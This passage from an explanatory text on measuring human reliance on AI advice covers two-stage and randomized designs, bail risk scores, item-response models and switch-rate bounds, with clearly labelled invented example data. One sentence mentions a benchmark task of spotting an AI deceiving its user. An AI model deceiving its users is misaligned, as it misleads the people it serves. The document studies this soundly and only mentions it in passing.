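Researchers can measure second thoughts directly by having another group answer twice without any advice. Suppose such a group gives the same 100 first answers as the people in the invented data. The researchers know what the AI would have advised, so they can sort the answers in the same way. On a second look, these people change 20% of their wrong answers and about 7% of their right ones.

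| First answer | AI's advice (hidden from the second group) | Cases | Changed after seeing advice | Changed without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 45 | 1 | 3 |

Six of the 21 switches would have happened without the advice. Subtracting them leaves 10 of 25 switches to right advice (40%) and 5 of 15 to wrong advice (33%). The gap between the two switch rates falls from 20 points to about 7, because people taking a second look correct mistakes more often than they abandon right answers. The second look alone raises accuracy from 60% to 64%, so the advice accounts for only five of the nine points gained.

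The third row concerns the mistakes that people share with the AI. People correct 3 of these 15 mistakes without advice, but only 1 when the AI agrees with them. A comparison like this could show whether an AI's agreement makes people less likely to correct their mistakes, which the pattern 000 alone cannot show.

Yan's experiment included a group of this kind, whose members answered, read a prompt inviting them to reread the scenario and keep or revise their answer, and answered again. Yan warns that the comparison with people who answered before seeing advice is not exact, because those people did not get the prompt. The prompt may have caused extra revisions, so subtracting all of this group's revisions from those made after advice could understate the advice's influence.

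Researchers can also collect such cases from the same people who receive advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), some participants saw the message "No advice available" on two of their eight tasks. They then saw the question again with their first choice filled in and could change it. The experiment tested how withholding advice affects people's later acceptance of it, but these tasks could also serve as a control, showing how often people change their answers without advice. However, the message might make people think the question is unusually hard.

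Neither kind of control can isolate the effect of commitment, because everyone in the comparison has already stated an answer. Measuring that effect requires a one-stage group, which sees the advice without answering first. To detect what people learned from earlier advice, a study also needs people who never saw any, like Green and Chen's group with no algorithm.

### Which findings carry over to products that show advice at once

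The exact rates from one workflow are a poor guide to another. In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's flags revised few of their diagnoses, but the flags clearly influenced radiologists who saw them with the X-ray. A hospital that saw only the two-stage results might wrongly conclude that radiologists ignore the AI. The two-stage rates are still the relevant ones if the hospital's own software asks for a diagnosis first.

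Evidence that people give up right answers after wrong advice should carry over best to products that show advice immediately, once researchers have allowed for people who would have changed their answers anyway. Someone who abandons an answer they had committed to would probably also have been misled by seeing the advice first. In yes-or-no predictions, X-ray readings and classroom scenarios, people who saw advice immediately agreed with wrong advice about as often as people who answered first, or more often. A two-stage study is therefore more likely to understate this problem than to exaggerate it, especially if the advice is persuasive text. A low RAIR is a weaker basis for predicting how people will use these products, because some of the reluctance to accept right advice may come from having already stated a different answer.

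Asking for a first answer can also change how two interfaces compare. In the apartment-pricing experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the harm from seeing the model's formula was no longer significant when people first priced the apartments themselves. A designer who finds no harm from an explanation in a two-stage study should repeat the test with the advice on screen from the start.

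## Estimating influence by comparing people with and without the AI

When a product shows its advice straight away, researchers have no record of what the person would have answered alone. They can still measure the influence of the advice by hiding it from some people at random and recording what the AI would have recommended to them. They then compare how often each group's answers agree with the AI's. If people who see the advice agree more often, the difference is an estimate of how much the advice changed their answers.

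### Two possible answers to every question

Statisticians describe this kind of comparison in terms of *potential outcomes*. A person facing a question has two potential outcomes, the answer they would give with the advice and the answer they would give without it. The advice influences the decision if the two answers differ. A researcher can observe only one of them, because a person can face a question for the first time only once.

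A two-stage study uses each person's first answer as a stand-in for the answer they would have given without the AI. A randomized study uses the answers of other people who didn't see the AI's advice. If chance alone decides who sees the advice, the two groups should be alike on average, so researchers can use the unaided group's rate of agreement with the AI to estimate how often the aided group would have agreed anyway, though they can't tell what any particular person would have done.

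effect on agreement = agreement rate with advice − agreement rate without advice

Because everyone answers only once, the estimate doesn't mistake second thoughts for influence, and nobody has committed to an answer before the advice appears.

Researchers need to calculate the effect separately for items the AI gets right and items it gets wrong. Suppose the first answers in the invented data came from an unaided group and the final answers from an aided group.

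| | Agreement without advice | Agreement with advice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 45 of 70 (64%) | 59 of 70 (84%) | +20 points |
| AI wrong | 15 of 30 (50%) | 20 of 30 (67%) | +17 points |

The advice seems to have moved people more when it was right than when it was wrong, after adjusting for how often unaided people disagreed with it. They disagreed with half of the wrong recommendations and only 36% of the right ones, so wrong advice had proportionally more disagreements that it could change. Dividing each rise in agreement by the number of unaided disagreements gives 14 of 25, or 56%, for right advice and 5 of 15, or 33%, for wrong advice. Without this adjustment, the advice seems to have moved people almost as much when it was wrong as when it was right.

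The true switch rates in the invented data are 60% and 40%, although these figures look like switch rates too. On the items the AI got wrong, six people switched to its answer and one person who had initially given the same wrong answer moved away from it, so the comparison between groups shows only a net rise of five people giving that answer.

### What the comparison leaves open

Dividing the rise by the unaided disagreements gives the true switch rate only if nobody moves away from an answer that the AI confirms. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this the assumption of no contrarian decisions. The next table applies their four classes of decisions to the invented data.

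| Class | Without advice | With advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | Matches the AI | Matches the AI | 44 | 14 |
| Yielding | Differs | Matches the AI | 15 | 6 |
| Never aligned | Differs | Differs | 10 | 9 |
| Contrarian | Matches the AI | Differs | 1 | 1 |

An experiment with separate groups can't reveal these counts, because each person answers only with the advice or only without it. On the items the AI got wrong, the experiment shows only that 15 of 30 answers matched the AI's without the advice and 20 of 30 did with it. Many combinations of the four classes fit those totals.

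| AI wrong, 30 decisions | Fewest switches | Invented data | Most switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Yielding | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Never aligned | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Contrarian | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Switch rate | 33% | 40% | 100% |

Without the assumption, then, the switch rate for wrong advice could be anything from 33% to 100%, which means an RSR between 0% and 67%. For right advice the same reasoning puts RAIR between 56% and 100%. In general:

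lowest switch rate = (agreement with advice − agreement without) ÷ (100% − agreement without)

highest switch rate = agreement with advice ÷ (100% − agreement without)

If the first formula gives a negative number, the lowest rate is 0%, and if the second gives more than 100%, the highest rate is 100%.

The top of the range is hard to believe because it requires 10 of the 15 people who would have agreed with the AI on their own to abandon that answer after seeing the AI give it too. A researcher who assumes that at most 10% of them would do so can narrow the range to between 33% and 43%. Some of them probably would, though, because people who are guessing might give different answers with and without the advice purely by chance. Such changes cancel out in the effect on agreement but not in the switch rate.

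Estimating RAIR or RSR from separate groups, as Berger and colleagues did for four of their datasets, requires either an assumption about how often people move away from the AI or a statistical model of the missing first answers.

Comparing the two groups can also show how often people switched to right answers. Wang and Baiocchi divide the gain in accuracy by the rise in agreement. In the invented data, that is 9 points divided by 19, or 0.47. If nobody was contrarian, about 74% of the switches were to right answers. (The true share is 15 of 21, or 71%.) Wang and Baiocchi show that in two of their models, where people yield to the AI regardless of whether it is right, the ratio is one less than twice the AI's accuracy. For a 70% accurate AI, that is 0.4.

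By that standard, the people in the invented data are barely better than indiscriminate. But those models also assume that unaided people agree with the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, which isn't true of anyone who does better than guessing. The unaided group provides a fairer benchmark. It disagreed with the AI 40 times, and the AI was right in 25 of those cases, so people who switched at random would have a ratio of (25 − 15) ÷ 40, or 0.25.

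### A judge with and without risk scores

A court can show a judge the advice in only some cases, since it can hardly ask the judge to announce two decisions in every case. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this between 2017 and 2019 with the Public Safety Assessment. This formula uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can either require *cash bail*, a deposit the person pays to be released, or accept a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit.

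Court staff calculated the scores for every case but put them in the file only if the case number was even. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed one judge's decisions. They classified arrested people by what each would do under either decision, for example someone who would commit a crime after a signature bond but not after cash bail. These classes depend on two potential outcomes for the same person, so the analysis needs stronger assumptions than random assignment justifies.

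Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoid those assumptions by asking only what each person would do after a signature bond. They analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and present the results as an illustration of their method ahead of the final analysis. The next table is based on counts from a preprint of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

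| | Scores hidden | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |
| Matched when it was a signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Matched when it was cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Judge required cash bail | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge matched the recommendation in 76% of cases with the scores and 70% without them, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. The scores raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the lowest possible switch rate is about 19%. The judge required cash bail about equally often in both groups, so the scores seem to have had more effect on which people had to pay it than on how many.

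### Outcomes that nobody sees

To judge whether the changes made the decisions better, Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as a mistake if the person commits a new crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have committed one after a signature bond. The second kind of mistake can't be observed, because once a judge has required cash bail, nobody can see what the person would have done otherwise. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decisions determine which cases have a ground truth.

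Random assignment avoids part of the problem. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime after a signature bond. Some of these people receive a signature bond, and researchers can count them. The rest receive cash bail they did not need. If more of these people receive signature bonds when the judge sees the scores, the number who receive unnecessary cash bail must fall by the same amount. The table shows this with invented numbers.

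| Per 100 people arrested | Scores hidden | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 56 | 58 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 19 | 17 |
| Cash bail, not needed | Unknown | Unknown, but 2 fewer |
| Cash bail, would have committed a crime | Unknown | Unknown, but 2 more |

In this example the scores prevent two mistakes of each kind, so the judge makes four fewer mistakes per 100 cases, even though nobody knows how many mistakes the judge made in either group. The calculation requires that the scores affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, the judge told people their scores and some of them behaved better out of fear.

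In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake or in the total. They describe the estimates as relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the number of cases gives a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points for the total. The scores shifted a net of fewer than 6 decisions in 100 towards the recommendation, so the experiment could have missed the effect even if every one of those shifts had been an improvement. It therefore provides no evidence that the scores helped this judge, and little evidence about how they would affect other judges.

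The same method can separate the effect on agreement with right recommendations from the effect on agreement with wrong ones. In cases where the formula recommended cash bail, a judge who grants a signature bond has overruled it, correctly if the person commits no crime and wrongly if the person does. Researchers can count both outcomes in each group and see whether showing the scores changed them. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran this analysis and found no clear improvement in either. They can't calculate an overreliance rate, because that requires the total number of wrong recommendations, and some of those can't be identified among the people who received cash bail.

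Comparing the judge with the formula alone is harder, because the formula didn't decide any of the cases by itself. The uncertainty comes from cases in which the judge required cash bail and the formula recommended a signature bond. These were 9% of cases without the scores and 7% of cases with them, few enough for Ben-Michael and colleagues to calculate useful limits. The formula alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, and they conclude that its decisions are less accurate. Across all cases, however, the judge is clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime. If the two count equally, the data don't show which is better overall.

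### When earlier advice affects later decisions

In Dane County the same judge decided cases with and without the scores, so even the decisions made without them came from someone who had seen the formula's scores in other cases. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) suggest two ways this could distort the comparison. A judge who likes to be consistent might ignore scores that appear in only half of the files. Or the judge might work out how the formula behaves and apply the same pattern when the scores are missing.

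Raji and Liu mostly model the first possibility. In their simplest version, the chance that a judge follows the advice after a disagreement rises in a straight line with the share of earlier cases that came with advice:

chance of following = *b* + *a* × share of earlier cases with advice

Suppose *b* is 20% and *a* is 40%, and the judge would disagree with the advice in 40 of every 100 cases. If the advice appears in half of the cases, the judge follows it in 40% of disagreements, which raises agreement by 16 percentage points. If it appears in every case, the judge follows it in 60% of disagreements, which raises agreement by 24 points. If a court ran the experiment and then adopted the scores for all cases, they would have 50% more influence than the court expected.

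An experiment that shows advice in half of the cases can also exaggerate the influence the advice would have in all of them. Raji and Liu describe judges for whom this would happen, because they follow the advice less as they see more high-risk warnings or more of its mistakes. Raji and Liu have not tested these models of judges' behavior on real judges. In one of their simulations, assigning the cases differently changed the estimated effect for one group of defendants by up to a factor of ten, but they assumed a judge who ignores the scores unless they appear in at least 60% of cases.

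Imai and colleagues looked for signs that the scores in one case affected decisions in later ones and found none. Raji and Liu object that the test shuffled the order in which the judge saw scores but kept the share of cases with scores the same. The test could detect a judge who reacted to the last few cases, but not one whose habits depended on seeing scores about half the time. Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai and colleagues acknowledged the test might have been too weak to detect an effect.

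Wang and Baiocchi call the effect on later unaided decisions the *skilling effect*. They define it as the difference between the unaided decisions of people who had advice on every earlier case and those of people who never had any. They define three other effects by comparing people with different histories at the same point in a sequence. The table uses invented accuracy figures for the twentieth case.

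| Earlier cases | Twentieth case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | No advice | 60% |
| No advice | Advice | 66% |
| Advice | Advice | 69% |
| Advice | No advice | 56% |

The *immediate effect* of advice, from the top two rows, is 6 points. The *habituation effect*, the additional gain from being used to the advice, is 3 points, so the *global effect* is 9 points. The skilling effect is 56% minus 60%, or −4 points, so these people have become worse at working alone. A researcher who took the advice away from experienced users and measured the drop would compare 69% with 56% and conclude that the advice helped by 13 points, but 4 of those points are there only because the advice had made their unaided judgement worse.

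A positive skilling effect hides part of the benefit instead, as in Green and Chen's experiment, where earlier advice had improved people's unaided estimates.

Measures of reliance have the same weakness. Suppose people in the invented data had picked up some of the AI's errors from earlier advice and, when working alone, agreed with 17 of its 30 wrong answers instead of 15. With advice, they still agree with 20. The apparent effect of wrong advice falls from five extra agreements to three, and the lowest possible switch rate falls from 33% to 23%. The AI would look less influential because it had already influenced the answers people gave when working alone.

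Researchers can avoid this by assigning advice by person rather than by case, which is impossible with a single judge. Wang and Baiocchi propose a more informative design in which some people always have advice, some never do, and others gain or lose it at randomly chosen times. This requires a much larger study. They simulated people who grow more inclined to agree with the AI. The design estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision only when the study included at least 175 people if habits changed a lot, or about 3,700 if they changed little. Those simulations assumed no skilling effect, so they don't show how large a study would need to be to detect one.

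Few researchers have examined whether the effect of algorithmic advice changes with repeated use or continues after the advice is gone. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of such advice published since 2023, in all of which at least some people received it more than once. Only 51 examined either question.

### Does a smaller gain show overreliance?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) infers overreliance by comparing people with and without AI help. The questions ranged from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to spotting an AI that was deceiving its user. On the questions where the language model GPT-5-mini was least confident, some people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The table shows people's accuracy on 122 of these questions, split by whether the model's own answer was right.

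| | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

The suggestions clearly improved people's accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that this asymmetry indicates overreliance. But someone who accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one would also improve when the AI was right and do as well as before when it was wrong. If wrong advice had misled people on balance, their accuracy on those questions should have fallen rather than risen.

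When the AI was right, its suggestions eliminated 17.4 of the 56.5 errors that unaided people made per 100 answers, or about 31%. If people had copied the AI indiscriminately, they would also have given up about 31% of their own right answers when it was wrong, and their accuracy on those questions would have dropped from 19.3% to about 13%. That 6-point fall is well outside the published interval. The interval is probably too narrow, since it matches a calculation that treats every answer as independent even though about three people answered each question. Still, the data are more evidence against indiscriminate copying than for it.

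Even the asymmetry is uncertain, because one gain being significant and the other not doesn't establish that the two differ. The difference between them is 12.1 points, with a p-value of about 0.08 by a rough calculation from the published intervals.

Xu and colleagues also report that people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong. But 22% of those adopted answers were correct, so some of the suggestions on "AI wrong" questions must have been right, presumably because the model's second choice was sometimes correct. The 61% therefore doesn't measure overreliance in the broad sense of agreeing with wrong advice. The correct suggestions could also explain why accuracy rose on those questions. People who rejected the suggestions were right more often (28.9%), but they may have rejected them because they already knew the answer.

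The suggestions may still have misled some people. The average effect on accuracy is a net figure, like the effect on agreement, so people who found the right answer in the second suggestion could offset those misled by a wrong first one. Xu and colleagues identified 15 questions on which both suggestions were wrong, most unaided people were right, and most people with suggestions were wrong. But each group had about three people per question, so some majorities would differ between the groups by chance.

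The comparison also supports only tentative conclusions about influence. Xu and colleagues collected unaided answers from 420 people and aided answers from 46, and do not describe randomly assigning people to the two conditions. They allowed all participants to search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as participants did not rely on AI alone, so the "unaided" answers may contain some AI advice.

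A more direct test would compare how often people with and without the suggestions gave the wrong answers that the AI suggested. If people with the suggestions gave those answers clearly more often, that would show that the suggestions had led them to make those mistakes, even though overall accuracy did not fall. Comparing the influence of wrong advice with that of right advice is harder, because the AI tends to be right and wrong on different questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing whether the advice on each question is right.

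## Inferring unrecorded first answers with a statistical model

Comparing people with and without the AI shows how much the advice changes answers on average, but not when people accept it. Someone might accept advice readily when unsure and ignore it when confident, and the average would not show this. Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates such differences in a one-stage design. It predicts what each person would probably have answered alone, then estimates how often the advice changed that answer.

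### The steps of the model

Tejeda and colleagues asked people to sort noisy photographs into categories, sometimes with AI advice and sometimes without. The model starts with the unaided answers. It uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each person is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

log[θ ÷ (1 − θ)] = *s* × *a* − *d*

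Here θ (theta) is the chance that a particular person labels a particular photograph correctly without help. The person's ability is *a*, the photograph's difficulty is *d*, and *s* measures how sharply the photograph separates able people from less able ones. If *s* is 1, *a* is 1 and *d* is 0.6, the right side of the equation is 0.4 and θ is about 60%. On a harder photograph with a *d* of 2, the same person would have a 27% chance of labelling it correctly. The model can therefore predict how likely someone would be to label a photograph correctly without advice, even if they saw it only with advice, as long as other people labelled it without advice.

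The next step concerns wrong answers. The model assumes that people who get a photograph wrong are equally likely to choose any of the wrong labels. If there are *L* labels, the chance of choosing one particular wrong label is:

*q* = (1 − θ) ÷ (*L* − 1)

With 16 labels and a θ of 60%, *q* is 0.4 ÷ 15, or 2.7%.

The last step adds the advice. If the hidden first answer matches the AI's, the model assumes that the person keeps it. If it differs, the person switches to the AI's answer with probability β (beta). This gives three formulas for the final answer:

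chance of the right answer when the AI is right = θ + (1 − θ) × β

chance of the AI's answer when the AI is wrong = *q* + (1 − *q*) × β

chance of a particular wrong answer that the AI did not recommend = *q* × (1 − β)

In the first formula, θ covers people who would have been right anyway, and (1 − θ) × β covers people who would have been wrong but switch to the AI's answer. The second formula likewise adds people who would have made the AI's mistake anyway to people who switch to it. The third covers people who make a different mistake and keep it.

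The published equation lists only these three cases. It leaves out the case where the person gives the right answer and the AI is wrong, which has a probability of θ × (1 − β) under the same assumptions. Without this case, the probabilities don't add up to 100%.

The model allows β to vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's accuracy. For decisions made with advice, it has to infer both the answer the person would have given alone and how confident they would have been. Letting β depend on confidence is reasonable. In an exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people initially disagreed with the AI 206 times, and each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer.

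However, the model assumes that, for a given combination of confidence levels, people switch equally often to right and wrong answers. RAIR is therefore β, RSR is 1 − β and the two add up to 1. In this model, people can tell right advice from wrong only by using confidence as a guide. To find out whether people also notice that a suggested label doesn't fit the picture, a researcher would have to estimate β separately for right and wrong advice.

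### One photograph worked by hand

Suppose a person has a 60% chance of labelling a photograph correctly without help, and switches half the time when the AI disagrees. If the AI is correct, the chance of a correct final answer is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The table gives every possible outcome with 16 labels.

| Final answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 80% | 30% |
| The AI's wrong answer | Not possible | 51% |
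| Some other wrong answer | 20% | 19% |

A researcher has to run this calculation backwards. If people with a θ of 60% give the right answer 80% of the time after right advice, then:

β = (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

This is the earlier formula for the lowest possible switch rate, which becomes exact under the model's assumptions.

The estimate of β is sensitive to θ, the person's unaided accuracy. If θ were 70%, the person would be right 85% of the time after right advice, and a researcher who assumed θ was 60% would calculate a β of 0.625 instead of 0.5.

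One decision isn't enough to estimate β, because it only shows whether the person was right or wrong. The model requires many decisions, and it makes each person's estimate more stable by assuming that people vary around a shared average.

Berger and colleagues did this calculation separately for each case in their datasets that lacked first answers. They replaced impossible results, such as negative switch rates, with zero. They also entered zero when no unaided person had disagreed, even though such cases contain no information about switching. Some of these replacements raise the average and others lower it, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

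The calculation can't show whether a person formed an answer before using the advice. Suppose someone copies the AI half the time without looking at the photograph, and otherwise ignores the AI. After right advice, they will be right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, the same as someone who forms an answer first and then switches half the time. The formulas for wrong advice also match. A β of 0.5 therefore describes how much the advice affected the answers, including those of people who may never have formed a first answer.

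### Checking the model against recorded first answers

Tejeda and colleagues ran a one-stage experiment with 60 people and a two-stage experiment with 75. Each person worked with one of three AIs: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. In the one-stage experiment, each person labelled 192 photographs with advice and 64 without, in alternating blocks. A typical photograph had 45 answers with advice and 15 without.

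| Accuracy with advice | Less accurate AI | Similar AI | More accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage design | 57% | 62% | 68% |
| Two-stage design | 56% | 61% | 65% |

They found no evidence of a difference in accuracy between the designs. They then compared the switching probabilities the model inferred from the one-stage experiment with the switch rates observed in the two-stage experiment. The numbers differed somewhat, but in both, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall.

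This is encouraging, but the model built in one part of the pattern. It forced average switching probabilities to fall as people's own confidence rose, so it could not have shown that confident people switched more. (The appendix says switching rises with confidence, which contradicts the published results and is presumably a slip.) The effects of the AI's confidence and accuracy are better evidence because the model did not impose them.

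The comparison also involves different people using different designs. If giving a first answer made people more reluctant to switch, a model that underestimated switching could match the two-stage results by accident. A more direct test would withhold some first answers in a two-stage experiment from the model and check whether it could recover the switch rates.

When Tejeda and colleagues tested the model on held-out one-stage decisions, it somewhat underestimated how much the advice improved accuracy. The appendix also says that the researchers took the most likely first answer for each decision with advice and treated it as observed, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. With 16 labels, the most likely answer is the right one whenever θ is above about 6%. With this shortcut, the model would therefore treat nearly every first answer as right, and couldn't account for any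 wrong answer that followed right advice. Presumably the software used the formulas above, which allow for every possible first answer.

Tejeda and colleagues also used the model to judge how well people had used the advice. They compared people's average switching probabilities with randomly chosen ones, and found that people's probabilities would lead to higher accuracy than 97%, 87% and 92% of the random ones for the three AIs. This is a fairly easy test, because many of the random strategies would accept advice from an unsure AI and reject it from a confident one.

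### Mistakes that people and the AI share

The assumption that wrong answers spread evenly over the labels matters most when the AI is wrong. In the worked example, it implies that only 2.7% of people would have given the AI's wrong answer without seeing its advice. Since 51% give that answer with advice, about 95% of those answers are due to switching under the model.

But people and AI systems often make the same mistakes. If noise hides a cat's ears and makes its face look longer, both may see a dog. Suppose 60% of unaided people correctly say "cat", 30% say "dog" and 10% say something else. The AI says "dog", and everyone ignores it. The final answers will still include 30% for "dog", and the model will calculate:

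β = (0.30 − 0.027) ÷ (1 − 0.027) = 0.28

The model will estimate that people switched to the AI's wrong answer in 28% of disagreements, although nobody switched. The next table shows how this error grows as more unaided people make the same mistake as the AI, with unaided accuracy held at 60%.

| Unaided people who make the AI's mistake | Inferred β if nobody switches | Inferred β if half switch |
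|---|---|---|
| 2.7%, as the model assumes | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 8% | 54% |
| 20% | 18% | 59% |
| 30% | 28% | 64% |

Estimating each photograph's difficulty doesn't solve this, because difficulty measures how many people mislabel a photograph, not which wrong label they choose. Tejeda and colleagues mention that the model could allow for people who favour certain labels in general, but that wouldn't help if people say "dog" only for this particular cat.

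Researchers can look for the problem by counting how often unaided people's mistakes match the AI's, which should be about one time in 15 if the assumption holds. They can also check accuracy after wrong advice. In the bottom row of the table, if nobody switches, the model predicts that only 43% of final answers will be right, but the true figure is still 60%.

Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so the assumption about labels can't fail. Shared mistakes still bias the estimates if researchers use people's average accuracy instead of their accuracy on each item. In the invented data, first answers are 60% correct overall but only 50% correct where the AI is wrong. If everyone ignores the AI, a researcher who knows only the 60% will expect 40% of answers to match the wrong advice, find that 50% do, and infer a switch rate of 17%. Using the overall average for right advice gives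 a switch rate of 11%. People who ignored the AI would therefore appear to follow it, and to follow it more often when it is wrong.

Berger and colleagues' data suggest that such overlap is common. In cases where an unaided person was right and the AI was wrong, they used a second unaided person to break the tie. The second person made the AI's mistake 53% of the time, without having seen its answer.

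This is why the model needs unaided answers to the same items. A hospital could collect them by having some doctors read a sample of scans without the AI, which is more practical than asking every doctor for a first diagnosis every time. But if each user asks a chatbot a different question, there may be no one else's unaided answer to use.

### Dropped answers, effort and learning

Shared mistakes make the model overestimate how often people switch, but other departures from its assumptions make it underestimate this. If people in the worked example abandon 5% of their correct first answers when the AI agrees with them, they will be right 77% of the time after correct advice (0.57 + 0.20), and the inferred β will fall from 0.5 to about 0.43.

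People may also look less carefully when they know the AI will help. If θ falls from 60% to 50% when advice is on the screen, people who switch half the time will be right 75% of the time after right advice. A model that still uses a θ of 60% will estimate β as 0.375 instead of 0.5. People who try less because they rely on the AI would therefore appear more reluctant to follow its advice than they are.

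The model also treats each person's ability as fixed, although people may improve with practice or get worse at working alone. Alternating blocks help because they spread the unaided answers over the whole experiment. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, estimates each person's ability separately before and after they use AI. A model of reliance could do the same, but it would need more unaided answers. A single ability score can also be too simple. Someone who knows animals well and vehicles badly would need at least two scores. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) criticises earlier uses of item response theory for ranking everyone and every question on one scale, and uses several skills instead.

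Participants saw the correct label after every photograph, so they could learn when to trust the AI. The model cannot represent that learning because β stays the same from the first photograph to the last. Li and Steyvers (2026) show in *Learning to Trust* how large such changes can be. They had 200 people each judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence. In the group with an ordinary AI, people initially accepted 72% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. By the last ten rounds, they accepted 90% and 18%, so an average over all 50 rounds would not accurately describe their behavior at either the start or the end.

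Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which people adjust their general trust in the AI, and the weight they give its stated confidence, each time they learn whether it was right. The size of the adjustment depends on how surprising the result is. Because the task gave people no basis for an answer of their own, the model describes how they learn to judge an AI but not how they weigh its answer against their own.

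Feedback also limits where the estimates apply, because a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a judge may never learn whether a decision was. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers ran a one-stage experiment with 132 people and the same kind of photographs, and found that people used the advice unusually well. They suggest that the feedback helped, along with people's familiarity with everyday objects and the request to rate their confidence.

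Small changes to the display can alter how often people switch. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers) compared advice shown with and without the AI's confidence in a two-stage experiment with 135 people. Showing the confidence raised the odds of switching by 56% for the least accurate AI and lowered them by 30% for the most accurate one. An estimate of β from one display may therefore be wrong for another.

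### Later models

Some researchers have changed what the model assumes about people. *Mix and Match* divides them into distinct types, each with its own way of using advice. This matters because an average β of 0.5 could come from people who all switch half the time, or from a group in which half always switch and half never do. A designer might leave the first group alone and try to help both halves of the second. *Decoding AI's Nudge* models advice as changing how people weigh the information in front of them, instead of assuming they form a first answer and then keep or replace it. This seems closer to what happens when the advice is on the screen from the start.

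In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) also model a person's unrecorded first answer, and use it to predict whether the person will keep paying attention to the AI. In their model, people pay less attention after the AI tells them something they already knew, and more after it saves them from a mistake or they make one by ignoring it. In simulations with the standard settings, people were right 83.6% of the time when the AI always gave advice and 86.6% when it gave advice selectively. The people were all simulated and the AI was never wrong, so these results can't show how changes in attention would affect overreliance.

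Conversations with a chatbot are harder to fit into this framework, because there may be no single piece of advice to accept or reject. Instead of a switching probability, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) estimates two abilities for each person, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with AI. In its data on 667 people, help from GPT-4o raised accuracy by 29 percentage points, and help from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23.

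The two abilities were distinct. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), people who gained more on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on questions it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80. This is hard to explain if people simply copied the AI, since copying helps only when the AI has the answer. But the model can't replace RAIR and RSR, because a high score for working with AI could come from asking better questions, spotting mistakes or both.

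Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, address the overlap between what people and the AI know. They treat each side's opinion as an amount of evidence and estimate how much weight the AI's evidence gets in the final answer. If a person and an equally capable AI have half their evidence in common, each side's evidence should get two-thirds of its full weight, because at full weight the shared half would count twice.

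They applied the model to 2,199 multiple-choice decisions by 315 people who had answered alone before getting help from one of the same two language models. The estimated overlap was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Correcting for shared evidence may therefore matter in mathematics but make little difference in moral reasoning.

Kong and colleagues conclude that people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. This probably overstates people's reluctance to rely on the AI. The researchers measured the strength of its evidence by its accuracy over up to 50 attempts at each question, and participants never saw those attempts. They also simulated a rule that used this accuracy and people's stated confidence to choose between the person's answer and the AI's. With GPT-4o, the rule raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With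 Llama, it did 1.4 percentage points worse than the real people, who could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

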